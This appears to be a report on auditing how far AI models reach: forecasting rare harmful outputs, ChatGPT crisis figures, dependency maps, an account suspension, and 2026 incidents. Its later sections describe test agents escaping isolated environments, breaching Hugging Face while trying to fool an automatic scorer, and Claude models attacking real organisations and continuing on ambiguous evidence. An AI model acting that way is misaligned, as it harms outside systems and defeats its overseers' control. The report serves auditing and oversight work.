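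Suppose the riskiest prompt in a typical hundred produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in a typical thousand does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460 at 10,000 prompts and one time in 60 at 100,000. An auditor who tested a thousand prompts and saw no harmful answer would therefore still have good reason to expect some in wider use. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results rather than comparing two points.

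To test their forecasting method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to obtain instructions for making them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. Their estimate of the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve described all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give people false reassurance.

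The overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 1,000 prompts each have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A developer that fixes only the prompts that regularly produce harmful instructions would leave most of that risk in place.

The method is promising but not yet a substitute for a large test. The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, but 100 million uses is 10,000 times larger than a test set of 10,000. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses other wordings and requires access that an outside auditor may not have. The models were from the 2024 Claude 3 generation. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assumed people would send the same kinds of prompts after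 release as the testers had sent before, but attackers change their approach when something fails, and ordinary users find new purposes. A developer could reduce this problem by repeating the forecast on recent conversations, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a form of monitoring.

### A small rate over a large population

OpenAI has disclosed one of the few real figures that show the effect of scale. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

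The figure counts people in a dangerous situation, not failures by the chatbot. To estimate failures, an auditor would also need to know how often ChatGPT answers those people badly, and OpenAI did not publish that rate for ordinary traffic. It reported that undesirable answers in this category had fallen by an estimated 65%, but an auditor can't calculate the current rate from that without knowing the original one. If one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people received a harmful answer, there would be 1,200 cases a week, compared with 60,000 if it were one in 20.

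The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of the rate for users, even though the definition used for messages is broader. Both figures can be right, since most messages from a person in distress may be about something else. A company or its critics could therefore quote whichever rate suits their case. For this risk, the rate per user is more useful because it is closer to the number of people who might need help. Counting single messages can also miss some of these people, because the signs can be spread across several messages, as OpenAI acknowledges in a post about recognising context in sensitive conversations.

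Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and software catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 1,000. More than nine in ten flags would be false. A slight change in the software's settings could halve or double the published rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The clinicians who judged the chatbot's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

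### Why failures arrive together

Averages can hide an important difference between one widely used model and many separate ones. Suppose 2,000 clinics each have their own software, with a 1% chance of a serious fault each day. About 20 clinics have a fault on a typical day, and the others can take their patients. Now suppose all 2,000 use the same model, which has a 1% chance each day of a serious fault that affects every copy. On an average of one day in 100, all 2,000 clinics fail at once. The average is still 20 a day, but pharmacists and emergency doctors who could cope with 20 clinics failing could not cope with 2,000.

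A single update can change how a default model treats people in crisis, and a faulty update could spread the same way. The best recent evidence of such a change comes from OpenAI's own tests of two versions of GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, OpenAI's automated grading found that the August 2025 version behaved as intended 27% of the time and the updated version 92% of the time. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to measure its progress, so some of the gain may come from training on the test's criteria. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations from its other models to safer ones, which probably protects people but makes more of them depend on the same few models.

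This is evidence that a change to a shared model affects many users at once. It does not measure how often failures coincide across users on an ordinary day, which would require comparing the answers different people receive at the same time. Checks at individual clinics can also prevent a change to the model from affecting users there.

Correlation also limits what a long series of tests can prove. An auditor who runs 10,000 tests on Monday has examined only one version of the model. If the developer updates it on Tuesday, the 0.03% ceiling no longer applies to the version patients are using. The auditor needs a smaller set of tests to repeat after every update, and a record of which version each clinic received and when.

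### Weighting people instead of counting them

A better basis for ranking models than the number of users is the number of exposures multiplied by the failure rate and the share of failures that nobody catches, weighted by how bad each failure would be. Ranking by users alone would put almost any popular app above the waterworks model, which has twelve users but can affect a whole city's drinking water.

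People use a hypothetical app that captions holiday photographs 100 million times a week, and it gets one caption in 1,000 wrong, or 100,000 a week. Patients ask the clinic's chatbot 700,000 questions a week, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, or 70 a week. The chatbot ranks higher if a dangerous answer about medicines is worse than about 1,400 wrong captions, and nearly everyone would agree that it is. If pharmacists catch half of the dangerous answers, this break-even point rises to about 2,900, and the order stays the same. Severity weights are matters of judgement, which a precise-looking score can conceal. Publishing the break-even point lets readers see how extreme a judgement would have to be to change the ranking.

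Vulnerability can raise risk in two ways. Some people are more likely to receive a bad answer, perhaps because they write in a language the developer barely tested or talk for so long that the model's safeguards weaken. Others may be harmed more by the same answer, as a patient with kidney disease might be by a wrong dose. The auditor should count the higher chance of failure in the failure rate and the greater harm in the severity weight, to avoid counting the same vulnerability twice.

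A small percentage of users can be a large group of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so an auditor cannot add them together to get a total. She can, however, run separate tests for each group and choose the number of tests based on how badly a failure could harm its members. At the clinics, she might write half of her test questions from the perspective of patients who take several medicines at once, even if they are only 5% of the chatbot's users.

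## How are integrations and downstream systems mapped?

The harm a wrong answer about medicines can do depends partly on where the answer goes. It may stay on the patient's screen, or the clinic's software may copy it into her medical record, where another program reads it months later. Counts of users or messages don't include this information, so the auditor needs a map of the connections between the model and whatever acts on its output. AI auditors have only recently started to draw such maps.

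In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon surveyed attempts to audit AI as an integrated system. Their searches in late 2024 returned 4,259 documents, about a third of them duplicates, and they kept the 58 that dealt with this kind of audit. Of these, 65.5% proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one, so the field has many proposed approaches but few results from using them. Fewer than 30% of the 58 covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems.

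Since the 1960s, aerospace firms have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together, and their auditors test the whole system to find system-level faults. The practice can still fail. Davis, Martin and Moon count failures of integration among the main causes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. They write that an update to the control software was released without adequate review and that the pilots were not properly trained to counter its errors.

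### Where the parts meet

An "inter-component" integration connects parts of a single AI system. In the review's example, a hospital sends patients' electronic records to a diagnostic model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The auditor checks whether the transfer introduces formatting errors that change the model's output. Data passes through these parts in a fixed order, so the auditor can often trace a bad result to its cause.

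A "system-environment" integration connects an AI system to the people and routines around it. In medicine, for example, doctors use a diagnostic system's recommendations when deciding which patients need care first. Auditors study these connections with surveys, scenario exercises and observation of people at work.

A "multi-system" integration joins two or more AI systems. For example, a commercial language model might summarise patients' records, and a separate model might use the summaries to predict clinical risk. Doctors then consider the predictions when choosing treatments. If a summary leaves out an allergy, the risk model can work as designed and still give a wrong prediction. Audits cover these connections worst. Davis, Martin and Moon found that most audits examined the upstream model and the downstream use separately, and that the companies on either side rarely worked together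 to trace the whole chain.

The audits also mostly measured things that have little to do with connections. Technical performance appeared in 69.0% of the documents. Only three of the 33 qualities that the reviewers identified were specific to integration:

| Quality | Share of documents | What an auditor would ask at the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 10.3% | Do the chatbot and the records system use the same format for doses? |
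| Completeness | 8.6% | Does the chatbot receive every drug on the patient's list? |
| Oversight | 6.9% | Who can overrule an approved prescription, and does anyone do so? |

None of the documents assessed whether the mapping was complete where one AI system feeds another. Davis, Martin and Moon think the auditors probably lacked access. This gap matters for measuring reach because an auditor who can't tell whether she has found every connected system can't say how far a mistake might travel.

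### Drawing the map

Fewer than 5% of the documents in the review referred to an established standard or certification, so an auditor has no agreed method to follow. She can build one from research on AI supply chains, the networks of companies, models and data behind AI products. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a network as a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows.

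She begins by listing the nodes, which means deciding what counts as one. Hopkins and colleagues use models and datasets. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) adds applications, while *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses whole organisations. A safety audit also needs to include the systems that receive the model's output and the people who are supposed to check that output. The right level of detail depends on who is looking. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) notes that a content moderation service looks like one component to an outsider, but to its own staff it is a model, several filters and a queue of cases for human review. A sensible rule is to split a node whenever its parts could fail separately or belong to different companies.

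She then draws the arrows and labels each one by what it carries. A data link passes information from one node to another. A control link lets one node change what another does, as when a chatbot cancels an appointment. A dependence link means one node stops working, or works worse, without the other. Two nodes may have all three links between them. The type of link affects what can go wrong, since bad information passes along a data link and an outage passes along a dependence link.

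The auditor starts at the model and follows the arrows outward. She lists everything that receives the model's output directly, then everything that receives something from those nodes, and so on. She has to ask new people at each step, because few organisations can see far along the chain. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a component's maker usually knows which components feed directly into it and may know the ones before those, but does not generally know the whole graph. The auditor should also follow the arrows backwards from the model and the product around it to find whatever could change their behaviour, such as the software that supplies patient records.

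A map needs to record the evidence for each link. For every relationship in their dataset, Cen and colleagues record the source document, its date, a supporting excerpt, and whether the evidence is explicit, strongly implied or merely implied. They also record whether the document describes the relationship as established, proposed or ended. Dates are essential because relationships change. One entry in their map describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while an April 2026 article they also quote calls the partnership "transactional, not exclusive".

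Some nodes must exist even though nobody outside the company can describe them. Bommasani and colleagues call these "dark matter" and give the example of GPT-4's training data, about which OpenAI disclosed nothing. Their software draws an empty placeholder for any undocumented component mentioned in another entry. An auditor should do the same so that readers notice the gap.

### A map of the clinic's chatbot

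The version of the clinic's chatbot that reads patient records and can approve repeat prescriptions also saves a summary of each conversation to the patient's record. Its map has six nodes: the model, the chatbot, the patient records, the prescription system, the pharmacy, and a tool at a nearby hospital that predicts which patients will need urgent care.

| Link | Type | What passes along it | Evidence | Confidence |
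|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model → chatbot | Data, dependence | Draft answers, without which the chatbot cannot reply | Contract and request logs | High |
| Records → chatbot | Data | Medication lists, trimmed to save space | The auditor's own test | High |
| Chatbot → records | Data | A summary of each conversation | Software settings | High |
| Chatbot → prescription system | Control | Approval of repeat prescriptions | A test with a fictitious patient | High |
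| Prescription system → pharmacy | Data | Prescriptions, which a pharmacist should check | A manager's answer to a questionnaire | Medium |
| Records → hospital tool | Data | Old summaries | One sentence in a hospital press release | Low |

The chatbot is one step from the model, the records and the prescription system are two steps away, and the pharmacy and the hospital tool are three. The model's developer may know only about the chatbot. The integrator knows about the systems it connected, but may not know about the hospital tool, because the clinic chain arranged that link itself.

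The pharmacist checks only prescriptions. If she catches half of the dangerous ones, she halves the harm on that branch of the map but does not protect patients whom the hospital tool misjudges. An auditor who applied a single catch rate to the whole system would overestimate its safety.

The map also contains a loop, because the chatbot writes summaries into the records and later reads them back. If it wrongly notes that a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, it reads that note at her next visit and treats it as fact. Suppose the chatbot gives ten dangerous answers a day, each one ends up in a summary, and software reads each summary four more times on average. Those ten answers then lead to 40 further exposures, which a count of bad answers would miss.

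The evidence is weakest for the hospital. Suppose the auditor is almost certain that the chatbot saves its summaries, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the hospital tool reads them. The auditor should keep this link on the map and check it, because a wrong prediction about urgent care could kill someone and a phone call to the hospital would probably settle whether the tool reads the summaries. Auditors should first check the links where the evidence is poor, the possible harm is serious and the answer is easy to get.

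### When the model becomes unavailable

Tracing wrong answers along the map's arrows shows only part of a system's reach, so the auditor should also ask what would stop working if the model were removed. Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost access to the Claude chatbot on 17 April 2026, when Anthropic suspended more than 60 of the firm's accounts.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Belo received what seemed to be an automated email about a breach of the usage policy, with no details, and could appeal only through an online form. About 60 employees lost the integrations and conversation histories they relied on for their daily work. Belo regained access after 15 hours. NDTV reported that the suspension was a false positive.

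The model had not given a bad answer, so testing its answers would not have predicted the disruption. Tom's Hardware notes that a cloud host or a login provider could have cut Belo off in the same way. That is a fair objection to treating the problem as peculiar to AI, but an AI safety audit should still cover availability wherever an interruption could injure someone. If patients at the clinics ask 100,000 questions a day, spread evenly, a 15-hour suspension would leave about 62,500 unanswered. Most of those patients could wait, but the delay could injure someone who had run out of insulin and relied on the chatbot to approve a repeat prescription.

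For each dependence link, the map should show who can cut it, how long work can continue without it, what information would be lost and what could replace it. Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, concluded that a firm should never rely on a single supplier. A second supplier helps, but it helps less if both depend on the same company. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If both rent computers from the same cloud company, and that company fails 0.5% of the time, the clinics lose both at least 50 times as often. To find the shared cloud company, the auditor has to map each supplier's own suppliers.

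A backup model also needs its own safety audit. Otherwise, during an outage, thousands of patients would get advice from a model that nobody had tested with the clinics' patient records or prescription system.

### Who holds the pieces

No single party has all the information needed for such a map. An auditor must combine several sources, each with its own blind spot.

| Source | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
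|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem graph | Researchers, usually in public | Announced links between companies or products | Private deals and internal systems |
| Model family tree | Model-sharing sites and the people who upload models | Which models developers adapted from which | Products that use the models |
| AI bill of materials, a list of a product's components | The product's supplier | The models, datasets and software inside it | Where the product's output goes |
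| API logs | The company that hosts the model | Which accounts send requests, and how many | What customers do with the answers |
| Tool-call logs | Usually the integrator | Actions that the model requested in other software | What people do afterwards |
| Customer questionnaires | Whoever sends them | Purposes, checks and working habits | Links that customers don't know about or won't admit |
| Incident reports | Companies, regulators, databases and the press | Links through which something has gone wrong | Links that have not failed yet |

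Public graphs have grown a lot since March 2023, when Bommasani and colleagues had documented 262 datasets, models and applications, with 356 dependencies between them. Cen and colleagues started with 36 model providers, searched the web for news of their deals month by month, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, but they counted a relationship again in each month that documents mentioned it.

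Cen and colleagues checked a random sample of 50 relationships against the original documents. They confirmed 45, could not check four because of problems such as deleted pages, and found one with the wrong status. This supports the accuracy of the recorded links but does not measure how many are missing. The check also did not cover the direction of each link, which an auditor needs to follow the map. About 80% of the links appeared in only one document. Cen and colleagues also acknowledge that their search favours English-language sources and the companies closest to large model providers.

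A map of organisations can exaggerate a model's reach as well as understate it. Cen and colleagues follow supply links for two steps and count 852 organisations downstream of OpenAI, but a path between companies does not prove that a model's output travels along it. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models and also sells data storage, so a firm that buys only the storage could be two steps from OpenAI without receiving any output from its models. A single link can also leave out an intermediary. The same dataset links OpenAI directly to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but according to the link's description, ByteDance gets the models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. An auditor who looked only at the link would miss Microsoft, which might be able to cut off ByteDance's access.

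Logs are better evidence because they record what happened, but the developer's API logs may show only one busy account when an integrator is serving 40 clinic chains. The integrator's tool-call logs would show each prescription that the model tried to approve. Neither set of logs would record a nurse copying the chatbot's advice into an email. A bill of materials would help the auditor trace what the chatbot is built on, since it should name the model and the software that trims patient records, but it would not cover the hospital.

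The auditor has to ask people about habits and informal links. The obvious method is to have each company describe its own part and then combine the answers. Hopkins and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring tool rejected an applicant, and the tool relies on a chain of suppliers whose models the employer can't inspect. Each supplier provides an approximate explanation of how small changes in its model's input would change the output, and the employer multiplies these explanations together.

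Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. If each link doubles the error it receives and adds one unit of its own, an error of one unit becomes 3, then 7, then 15 after three more links. If each link instead shrinks the error it receives, the total levels off. In their simulations, combined explanations from longer and more branching chains differed more from those of someone with access to the whole system. Applicants who followed the combined explanations would have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection.

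The simulations used equations, small networks and artificial data, so their error rate will not carry over to questionnaires, but the warning is still relevant. If a clinic manager passes on the integrator's claim that the developer tests for drug interactions, the auditor should ask the developer.

Incident reports can reveal links that nobody thought to mention, but their details need checking. Molina complained that Anthropic had taken down his "entire organization with 60+ accounts". Business Today (2026) wrote that Anthropic had suspended more than 60 accounts, "including Belo", as if Belo were one of many customers affected. Davis, Martin and Moon refer to more than 60 of Belo's "downstream accounts", which sounds like Belo's customers. These last two descriptions suggest dozens of separate nodes, but Molina's own words support mapping the accounts as 60 employees inside one node.

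Incident databases rarely list the systems that depended on the AI involved. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI. Its entry on the fintech firm Belo, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), gives the industry, the type of harm, the groups affected and an AI-written summary. It does not list the systems that depended on Claude, which another firm would need to know to judge whether it is exposed to the same failure.

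### How published weights break the trail

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses much of this evidence. If the clinics' integrator runs its own copy, the developer has no request logs and may not know that the clinics exist. The danger that Belo faced doesn't arise, because the developer can't suspend the integrator's access, but it also can't warn the integrator directly about a fault.

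Most public traces of such models are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models there and links adapted models to their "parents" in family trees. Some families are very large, and some span several generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads on the site go to models that developers have adapted at least twice.

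A model family tree depends on what people choose to write when they upload their models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used trained annotators to answer questions such as whether a model derives from another one, and sent them to research papers and code when the model's own page was not enough. These pages may be getting less informative, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that model descriptions become shorter from one generation to the next and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

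Even an accurate tree does not show which safeguards a model has inherited, so the auditor has to test the adapted model itself. The same study finds that adapted models tend to drift from supporting many languages towards English only. A parent model that passed safety tests in Somali could therefore have a descendant that handles Somali badly. Hopkins and colleagues found that a developer who adapts a model can also undo the fairness its makers built in, though doing so compromises other goals.

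If the integrator won't say which model it used, the auditor may be able to guess by comparing the system with known models. Models in the same family tend to share more traits than unrelated ones, so a close resemblance suggests which model the system was built on. This isn't proof. Hopkins and colleagues point out that adaptation blends its inputs, and different inputs can produce the same behaviour.

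If a model's weights are published, an auditor who knows the integrator started with that model can examine its inner workings without asking the developer. But the model is only one node in the system. Neumann and Singh warn that the software around an open model can remain just as hidden as the software around a closed one. The clinic's record-trimming program, for instance, would be no easier to inspect.

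### What a complete map still misses

Even a map with every node and link drawn correctly shows only which components can affect which others. It doesn't show what happens when components act on one another's output, a process Neumann and Singh call a cascade. One component's effects can amplify, weaken or cancel another's, so a cascade may make a system safer or more dangerous.

One hypothetical example is a mental health chatbot that a company offers its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves his recent messages, which mention deadlines and late nights at work. An outside AI service analyzes all these messages, classifies them as a mental health crisis, and triggers a crisis plan. A model with published weights then generates a therapeutic reply based on the plan. The system has now turned an ordinary complaint about a busy week into a high-priority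 case with a formal report.

This is a story, not an experiment, so it shows that such an escalation is conceivable but not how often one would occur. It is useful because every component may have done its job. The database found relevant messages, the service erred on the side of caution, and the model followed the plan. An auditor who tested the parts separately and called the whole safe would make an abstraction error.

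To find such a cascade, an auditor could send the same message through the system repeatedly while switching components on and off. If the service reports a crisis only when it receives the late-night messages, the combination is the cause. Testing every combination is difficult because ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible settings. Testing the full system, then removing each component and each pair of components in turn, takes only 56 settings but would miss a problem that appears only when three particular components are absent. The auditor can use the map to prioritize components that pass data to one another.

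Cascades also change from one use to the next. In the workplace example, the crisis plan takes effect only after the outside service returns a positive result. If one message in 1,000 triggers the plan, an auditor who watches 500 independent messages has about a 61% chance of never seeing it used. She should therefore also read the rules that determine each message's route. AI agents that choose their own tools while working are even harder to map, because some links do not exist until the agent creates them.

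Neumann and Singh acknowledge that an auditor could avoid the problem by testing the finished product and ignoring its parts. That may be the better choice for someone who only has to decide whether the chatbot is safe enough to use today. It is cheaper, and it captures the combined effect of components the auditor doesn't know about, at least in the situations she tests. But she won't learn which part to fix, or whether the result will hold after a supplier changes its software.

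Neumann and Singh's second kind of cascade runs between organisations, each of which can usually see and control only the components it manages. In the workplace example, suppose the outside service lowers its threshold to miss fewer real crises, and its own test results improve. The employer sees a rise in formal reports and doesn't know why, and the developer of the open model sees nothing. An employee who objects to a report about him might go to the employer, which holds the file but can't explain the decision behind it.

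An auditor could close some of these gaps by collecting information from each company in confidence and combining it. Neumann and Singh note that revealing a system's safety instructions could help people get around them, and a detailed map would show an attacker which component to target. The auditor could therefore publish the links, the strength of the evidence and the unexplained gaps, while keeping the instructions and access details private.

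The companies could also agree to tell one another about changes. The outside service could warn the employer before it changes the threshold, and the employer could rerun a small set of test messages. The developer of the open model is unlikely to make such an agreement. The employer's copy won't change unless the employer changes it, but if the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can only post a public warning and hope the people running the model read it.

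## How far do AI agents and unreleased models reach?

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and choosing each step as it goes. This means it can reach systems that no dependency map shows. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The model behind most of the activity had no customers, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Its reach would have been close to zero if measured by number of users, even though it affected another company's servers.

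### Reach without customers

A model that only its developer's staff can use may still affect outsiders through the code it writes, the data it handles and the networks it acts on. Suppose the developer of the clinics' model has an unreleased, more capable successor, and its engineers ask the new model to rewrite the filter that blocks dangerous answers about medicines. If the new model introduces a mistake, the faulty filter would check the answers to all 100,000 questions that patients ask each day, even though no patient ever talks to the new model. If the engineers let the new model read old conversations to find test cases, it could expose those conversations. And if its computer has an internet connection, it could affect people who have nothing to do with the clinics.

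Companies hold models more capable than the ones they sell. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by April its own use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access. An audit that starts only when a company prepares a product for release would miss all of that use.

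### Why access belongs in the scope

In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, tied audits to a system's "affordances", the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. They worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their framework starts from the harm a system might do and works backwards through its causes. The harm comes from the system's behaviour, which depends on what the system is able to do, what it tends to do, and what its surroundings allow.

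Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any access imaginable. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the access it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after using its current access to get more. For instance, a language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but able to browse the web and find a calculator. The addition is then a reachable capability, though not yet a contextual one.

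A system can become more dangerous without any change to the model. This would happen to the clinics' chatbot if the integrator let it approve prescriptions after an auditor had tested only its answers. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances. That covers wider distribution, new tools, weaker guardrails, and training in which the system interacts with the outside world.

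They also argue that the usual line between training and deployment matters only because it roughly tracks how much access a system has. A model that browses the internet during training may need more scrutiny than a finished product that can only summarise documents. Auditing should increase with either capability or access. But narrow access does not guarantee safety. They imagine a very capable system, connected only to one terminal, that manipulates its researchers into giving it more access.

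Following the recommendation literally would be expensive because engineers may change an agent's tools several times a day. Sharkey and colleagues say they put safety ahead of cost and political viability, and Apollo Research, which aimed to work as an outside auditor, stood to benefit from more auditing. It would be more practical to approve a class of access, such as reading public web pages, in advance and require a new assessment only when a system moves to a riskier class.

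Access can also change without anyone proposing it, which is a harder problem. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) distinguishes deployment audits, which check the access a company means to give, including to its own staff, from security audits, which look for access it gives by accident. Auditors doing either kind need to distinguish between permissions (what someone has authorised the system to do), connections (what it can technically reach) and effects (what it has actually changed). The incidents of 2026 show how much these three can differ.

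### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards that protect its commercial products and relied on isolation instead. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents could install software packages through a service OpenAI hosted, but the company did not intend them to reach the internet or communicate with one another.

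*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents, many of which had impossible tasks, were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

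The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that they downloaded four private code repositories, stored material in a user's account at an unnamed company, and used software belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud host, as a relay. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, so an audit covering only those would have found nothing wrong.

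How long discovery took depends on which event is counted as the start. Agents first got unintended internet access on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were exchanging messages, and advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed its security tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

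Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the main intrusion began and 55 days after agents first reached the internet.

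OpenAI's staff had therefore seen parts of the problem weeks before they understood it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current software for reading models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the June alert did reach people, and they let the run continue. An auditor who checked only whether alarms worked would have missed that failure.

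The independent investigation covered little of this. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed any important removals. The findings about the agents' behaviour have some independent support, but the explanation of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

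The incident also does not show that ChatGPT would attack other companies. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. That is reassuring about the product, but applying the result to OpenAI's research environment would be an abstraction error, because those protections were absent there.

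### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching records of its own security tests. It found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into real systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these runs affected three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environment.

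In one test, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data from an organisation that had the same name as a fictional target. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used what it obtained there to get further into the company's infrastructure. Claude had not chosen the company as a target, so a list of intended targets would not have included it. In the last case, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

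The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by the end of the month had noticed nothing. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls its review proactive, which is fair because nobody forced the company to look. The objection is also fair, because Anthropic looked only after a competitor's disclosure.

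Anthropic's first search also missed a set of records, which the company came across in August while collecting records for METR. In that set it found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

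Reading samples of records is a poor way to find events as rare as six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of one run in ten would have missed them all about half the time. Testing whether the environment could reach the internet would have revealed the problem before the first run.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, from points in the middle of the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its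 own in the original incident but continued in most of the re-runs. Relying on a model's good judgement is therefore much less safe than closing the connection.

### Different failures behind the same boundary

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrongly believed that their test environments had no internet access. Anthropic's environment already had an open connection, so the company misjudged what Claude could do there. OpenAI had tested its environment and believed it was closed, but misjudged what its agents could reach from it.

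In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. Checking for an accidental connection would not have helped, because the access was intentional.

| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Install software; no internet use or contact between agents | Break into a fictional target; no stated limit on where to look | Use the internet, within limits that the model exceeded |
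| Connection | Closed by design, but agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Effect | Breach of Hugging Face; use of accounts on four other services | Break-ins at three organisations, and a fourth incident found later | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |

In Anthropic's tests, both the permissions and the connections were unclear. The statement "you have no internet access" describes the environment, so once it turns out to be false, it leaves unclear what the model may do. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to list the allowed targets and actions. Clearer instructions may reduce the number of attacks, but a model can disobey them, so the tester still has to check the connection.

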